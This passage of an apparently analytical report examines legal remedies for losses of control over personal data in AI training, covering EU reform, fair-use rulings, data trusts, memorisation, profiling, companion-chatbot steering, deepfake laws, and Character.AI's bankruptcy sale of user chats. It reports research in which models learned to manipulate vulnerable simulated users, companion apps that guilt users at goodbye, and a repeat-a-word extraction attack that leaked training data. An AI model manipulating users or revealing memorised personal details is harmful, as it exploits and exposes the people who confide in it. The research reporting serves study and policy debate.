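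None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament has to adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and that members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027. He also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' text, although noyb counts Germany among the text's supporters.

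In a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, 64% opposed using personal data for AI without consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and comes from an industry used to strict rules.

### Copying text from the web

People whose words a developer copies from a public website usually never hear about it. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. Under the draft, a company may not have to tell each person individually if that would take disproportionate effort. This is reasonable when a company copies billions of pages, but it also makes compensation claims very unlikely.

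The guidance describes well what a careful firm would do: decide in advance what data it needs, consider synthetic data, skip websites that clearly object to scraping or mostly contain certain kinds of personal data, and filter or pseudonymise what it collects. A firm that expected to pay only a licence fee would have little reason to take these steps. The threat of a fine or a deletion order gives it more reason, especially if the regulator treats the list as the standard of care.

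When a developer buys data, whether the people in it consented still depends on what the seller told them. OkCupid shared users' photos with Clarifai after telling those users that it wouldn't. A buyer should check what the seller promised the people in the data, and insist that the seller pay if that promise turns out to have been broken.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to disclose information about their training data, including whether it contains personal information. That could make unlawful use easier to detect, which would lower the payment needed to deter it. But a general statement that the data includes chats wouldn't reveal that it includes chats from people who refused consent.

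Google would prefer lawmakers not to regulate training. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued in June 2026 that regulation should "address outputs, not inputs", according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026). Regulating outputs could help someone whose address a model reveals, but it would not help the two million people, because their chats never come out of the model.

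### Fair use and the price of a licence

Copyright owners are in a stronger position than chatbot users, because some developers pay them. Whether developers must pay in the United States depends on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts disagree about whether it covers training.

In June 2025 Judge Alsup called Anthropic's training on books fair use. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same San Francisco court, ruled for Meta in a similar case, but mainly because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence. He thought that in many cases training without permission would be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

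In a third case, the start-up Ross Intelligence had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search tool. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in Delaware, held that this wasn't fair use. Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware.

The judges also disagreed about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. Bibas thought that damage to a potential market for training data was enough. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count such fees because the argument is circular. Developers will pay for training data only if the law requires permission, so the existence of a market can't easily prove that the law requires it.

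The same circularity affects personal data. If European law lets companies train on chats without consent, no company will pay for permission, and a court that later wants to estimate a reasonable fee will have no sales to base it on.

A few licences for text have published or reported prices:

| Licence | Price | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp's newspapers, to OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | The publisher |
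| Reddit's posts, to Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | Reddit |
| HarperCollins books, to a technology company (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years | Half to the author, half to the publisher |

HarperCollins asked each author first. The children's writer Daniel Kibblesmith publicly refused and said he would probably do it for a billion dollars. Like some survey respondents, he named a very high price because he didn't want to sell. The price for willing authors was higher than the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid for pirated copies.

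Reddit is the closest comparison to a chatbot, since ordinary people wrote the posts. Google's payment came to about 82 cents a year for each of the about 73 million people who used Reddit daily at the time, and none of it went to the people who wrote the posts.

A licence fee depends heavily on the comparison used to set it. Suppose each of the two million chatbot users typed 20,000 words. At the rate for a 100,000-word book licensed for $5,000, or five cents a word, each user would get $1,000. At Reddit's rate, each would get 82 cents for a year's use. Neither is a good match, because publishers select and edit books and anyone can already read Reddit, whereas chats are unedited and private. A judge would have reason to prefer the Reddit figure as a measure of the text's value for training, but it includes nothing for the loss of privacy.

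### Bargaining as a group

Songwriters once had a similar problem, because they couldn't negotiate separately with every bar that played their songs. In 1914 American songwriters formed ASCAP, which sells bars and broadcasters a single licence for all its members' songs and divides the money among the members. If ASCAP and a buyer can't agree on a price, a federal judge sets one.

In 2019, the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed "data trusts", in which people would hand their personal data rights to a trustee who must act in their interest. People could choose between trusts with different policies. The EU's 2022 Data Governance Act sets rules for companies and cooperatives that manage data on people's behalf.

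The earlier profit figures show what users could gain by bargaining as a group. The model earns $60 million with web text alone and $100 million with everyone's chats as well, so a single trust representing all users could withhold chats worth $40 million. If the users who allowed training and those who refused joined two rival trusts instead, each could withhold only what its own chats add to the rest, which is $18 million for one and $10 million for the other, or $28 million in total. The total is lower because the chats overlap, so a company can use the prospect of a deal with one trust to bargain down the other.

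Suppose the company has 20 million users and splits the gain evenly with a single trust. Each user would get $1 over the model's lifetime, before the trust's costs. Two rival trusts would get an average of 70 cents per user. Either amount is close to what Reddit received per daily user, and is hardly worth the trouble of joining a trust.

A trust could therefore do more for its members by negotiating terms than by collecting money. It might insist that training be off by default, that the company delete chats after a set time, or that an auditor check the training data. Those are closer to the terms business customers already get.

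A data trust's bargaining power would still depend on the law. ASCAP can charge bars because playing a song in public without permission is unlawful. In a country that allowed training without consent, a data trust could only threaten to have all its members object at once, and an AI company could wait to see how many did. In the United States, competing sellers who agree on a price also risk breaking antitrust law, which is why ASCAP has operated under a court-supervised settlement since 1941.

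A trust also could not consent on behalf of the relatives and former partners its members discuss, or stop members' data from revealing facts about people who never joined. It would have to decide what to do about members who don't want to sell. If it licensed everyone's chats for $1 each, it would override the wishes of the 200,000 people who want $123, as the company did by ignoring the switch. HarperCollins avoided this by letting each author say no, and a trust could do the same, though everyone else would receive a slightly smaller payment.

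## How AI models treat their users

So far, the loss of control has come from companies collecting, sharing, or training on data without permission. A finished model can cause further losses by revealing one person's data to others, inferring traits a person never disclosed, using what a person confides to steer them, or imitating their face or voice.

### Revealing what someone wrote

Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, especially repeated ones. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage appearing ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Most chats occur only once, which gives the two million chatbot users some protection, but people often repeat their names, employers and illnesses across chats.

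In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of that data for $200 in fees. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

When a model reveals a personal detail it learned from a user's chat, the harm resembles a data leak, so compensation for the loss of control fits best. But the claimant has to prove that the model learned the detail from their chat, rather than from a public web page or another user, and that it didn't just guess.

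Engineers test for this with membership inference, which checks whether a model predicts a passage suspiciously well. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues gave the test favourable conditions by training many comparison models. Given one passage from the training data and one from outside it, the test still picked the right one less than 70% of the time in realistic settings, when guessing would give 50%. Few individual claims could rely on such weak evidence. The company's own records would be much better evidence, which is a reason to make the company produce them, or to ease the burden of proof as the Dresden court did for users of Meta's services.

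### Inferring what someone never wrote

A model can also work out facts that a person left out. In a 2023 experiment by Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich, GPT-4 read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guessed traits such as their location, income and sex. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, though the researchers scored it only on traits that human labellers could identify. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" is a clue to their location, because the manoeuvre is associated with Melbourne. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to their owners. They found up to 68% of the matches, with 90% of their answers correct.

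A model's ability to infer personal traits from someone's writing comes from millions of other people's writing, so removing that one person's data from training wouldn't prevent the inference. Model deletion and a share of the training profits are therefore poor remedies. The loss happens when somebody runs the model on a person's words. A fixed sum for each person profiled without permission is a better remedy, because courts then don't have to decide how much an inference is worth. The Austrian postal service's algorithm for estimating political leanings was an early case of such profiling.

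A fixed sum would also avoid a problem of proof. Someone who doesn't get a job can rarely show that an inferred illness was the reason, and there may be no record of the inference, since a model can use it in one reply without the company storing it.

### Steering someone with what they disclosed

A chatbot that remembers past chats can use what it knows about a user's bereavement or debts when it answers. Training can teach it to exploit that knowledge without anyone intending this. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

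Researchers disagree about how much personal details add to a model's persuasiveness. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. In a study of about 77,000 British adults and 19 models the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade had a much larger effect. Both studies used debates about public questions, so neither shows how persuasive a companion chatbot could be with personal details a user has shared over months.

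Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot answered with tactics such as guilt or hints of what the user would miss. When the researchers tried these replies on American adults, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chatbot company in the example has 100,000 subscribers who have told the chatbot they are lonely, and the model mentions this when they try to cancel. Without those appeals 20,000 would have cancelled, but only 15,000 do. Of the 85,000 who stay, 80,000 would have stayed anyway, so the chance that the appeals swayed a given subscriber is only one in 17. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the appeals more likely than not made the difference, so every claim would fail, even though the appeals certainly kept 5,000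 customers.

Disgorgement avoids this problem because it depends on what the company gained from all its users. If each retained customer brings in $100 of profit, the gain is $500,000. The company could measure it by switching the appeals off for a random group of users and comparing their cancellations with everyone else's, as software companies routinely do to test changes. This makes the gain much easier to apportion than it is for training data. But if the company has a one-in-five chance of being held liable, the payment would have to exceed $2.5 million to deter it.

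### Whether steering is a loss of control over data

Citron and Solove would treat the lonely subscribers' experience as a privacy harm. Their classification lists manipulation and lack of control as separate harms to autonomy. On this view, a company wrongs someone who confides in a chatbot for comfort once it uses what they said to keep them subscribed, even if nothing worse follows. The GDPR gives this argument a legal basis, since it bars companies from reusing personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for.

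Others would regulate steering through consumer protection law and product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. The leading example is Megan Garcia's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product to the extent that they concerned its design. The judge did not have to decide who controlled her son's data. Similarly, a coalition of state attorneys general asked AI companies for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. The EU also put its ban on seriously harmful manipulation in the AI Act, not in the GDPR.

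The best argument for this second view is that steering often needs no personal data. The replies to goodbyes that De Freitas studied would work on a stranger, so a remedy for misused data would not cover them. Consent is also a problem, because users who turned on the memory feature have arguably kept control of their data and been manipulated anyway. The harm-based definition that Gajavalli and colleagues prefer avoids this problem, because a harmful use counts even if the person agreed to it, but it no longer uses control as the test.

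Steering therefore seems to be a loss of control over data only where a company uses information that the person had withheld, deleted, or given for another purpose. Product liability would be a poor remedy for other steering because it compensates tangible injuries, which few of the 5,000 subscribers who stayed would have. A few months' extra fees would not be enough to pay for a lawyer.

### Imitating a face or voice

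A voice-cloning system turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the speaker, then generates new speech that fits the description. Some systems need only a short sample. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested cloned voices on listeners in 2025. The listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

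A licence fee is a natural price for the use of someone's voice or face because people already sell both. Two voice actors accused the start-up Lovo of selling clones made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes, and in July 2025 a federal judge in New York let part of their suit proceed. A court could use the actors' usual rates as a starting point.

A hypothetical licence fee is a bad measure of damages for sexual deepfakes because it implies that the victim might have agreed for money. The Bundesgerichtshof called that implication demeaning in a 1958 case about a show jumper. Legislatures have turned to fixed sums instead.

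The loss from a deepfake is easier to prove than the loss from the other three uses, because anyone who knows the victim can recognise them. The difficulty is finding someone to sue. The deepfake's maker may be anonymous, and the developer can argue that a user uploaded the sample and that the victim's data was never in the training set.

### Laws that set a sum

American legislators have attached sums to chatbots and deepfakes in several laws and bills:

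| Law or bill | Sum | Who can claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if more | A person injured by the violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion chatbot law | Up to $15,000 a day | The state's attorney general | In force since November 2025 |
| California's sexual deepfake law | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 for malice | The person depicted | In force |
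| DEFIANCE Act (federal) | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment | The person depicted | Passed the Senate, no House vote |
| NO FAKES Act (federal) | Up to $750,000 per work for platforms | The person imitated | Passed a Senate committee in June 2026 |

California's chatbot law requires companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Users known to be minors must also get regular reminders to take a break. The law doesn't forbid a chatbot from exploiting what users have confided, so the 100,000 lonely subscribers would probably get nothing under it. The $1,000 also goes only to people injured by a violation. They don't have to prove the size of their loss, but they do have to prove that the violation caused it. People in Illinois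 can claim for an unauthorised face scan without proving either.

Congress could override such laws. In May 2026 a coalition of 44 attorneys general opposed a federal children's safety bill that would displace state rules on chatbots, according to the California Attorney General's *Don’t Call It Kids’ Safety if Kids Aren’t Safe* (2026).

The DEFIANCE Act would offer individuals the largest sums. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, the bill would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it without consent. They would have ten years to sue, and could claim either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits. A company whose image generator produced the picture might avoid liability by arguing that it did not know, so the bill would mainly deter people who request and share such pictures.

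The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on 13 January 2026, amid anger over sexual images on Elon Musk's platform X (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). An earlier law makes platforms remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it gives victims no money. In November, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) described the bill as stalled in the House. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

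The NO FAKES Act would cover voices and likenesses in general. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) describes it as the first federal right over AI-generated replicas, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved it. Because the bill would also make platforms liable, it would reach companies that can pay damages, which the DEFIANCE Act often would not.

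### Italy's fine on Replika

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the San Francisco company that makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board, the authority found breaches of the GDPR's rules on legal grounds for using data, on informing users, and on building data protection into a service. It also ordered the company to comply with the regulation. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had manipulated or hurt anybody, which is the main advantage of using data law against companion chatbots. But the fine went to the state, and users received nothing.

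The authority reserved the right to investigate separately whether Luka had a legal ground for using the data behind Replika's AI at every stage, which would include training. No result from that inquiry and no appeal against the fine are publicly known. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, lists the fine as the 74th largest of 3,051.

*Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) explains that in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI. The court found that the authority lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. Large AI companies with a European headquarters can argue that only the regulator in that country may pursue them. Luka could make that argument only if it had such a headquarters.

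### Character.AI and the ability to pay

Like Clearview, Character.AI could not have paid large awards to its users. The company, whose users talk to invented characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023. Several families, including Garcia's, sued it over teenagers' self-harm and suicide, and it settled some of the suits in 2026 (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In 2025 it had stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats.

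On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a company deal with its debts and sell assets under court supervision. It owed more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

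The lawsuits were not the only cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of the court papers, reports computing costs of $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026 and losses of $8 million to $9 million a month.

The most valuable things Character.AI had left to sell were its platform, models and user accounts. It chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated one day earlier. The judge later made the company name the bidder's backer, an investment firm called Octave Advisors. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract signed in November. It required a court order that let the chats move without anyone's further consent and freed the buyer from liability for past conversations.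 Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included chats with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer could have resold the data and would not have had to honour requests to delete it. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the states also quoted the company's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

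American bankruptcy law restricts a sale that conflicts with the company's privacy policy, and can require a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its policy already allowed the transfer, and that the judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid of over $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million to license some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is "a sale of user data to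 a data buyer", because the data moves with a platform that will keep running. It says that no accounts or data of under-18s will transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

The company's distinction makes little difference to adult users. They confided in one company, and another will hold their chats without having asked them.

Monetary remedies could do little for these users. The two deals bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owes. If each of the 21 million account holders were owed $100, the total would be $2.1 billion, and the cash would pay each of them about $2 even if nobody else were owed anything. A company losing $8 million a month also has no overall profit to disgorge, and awarding each person a fixed $1,000 would only add claims it could not pay.

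Deletion needs no cash, but the chats and models are part of what the buyer is paying for, so destroying them would leave less money for creditors, who could include people the chatbots had injured. The loss may be modest, since the winning cash offer was about two and a half times the opening one even though it excluded the minors' accounts. But competition between bidders may explain the rise.

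The other option is to attach duties to the data, so that whoever buys it must keep the seller's promises. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the court appointed an ombudsman and the buyer agreed to keep honouring customers' requests to delete their data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract for the sale of Character.AI left out all nine conditions the states had set. The signed contract went further and called for a court order that put no duties on the buyer beyond those the buyer had accepted.
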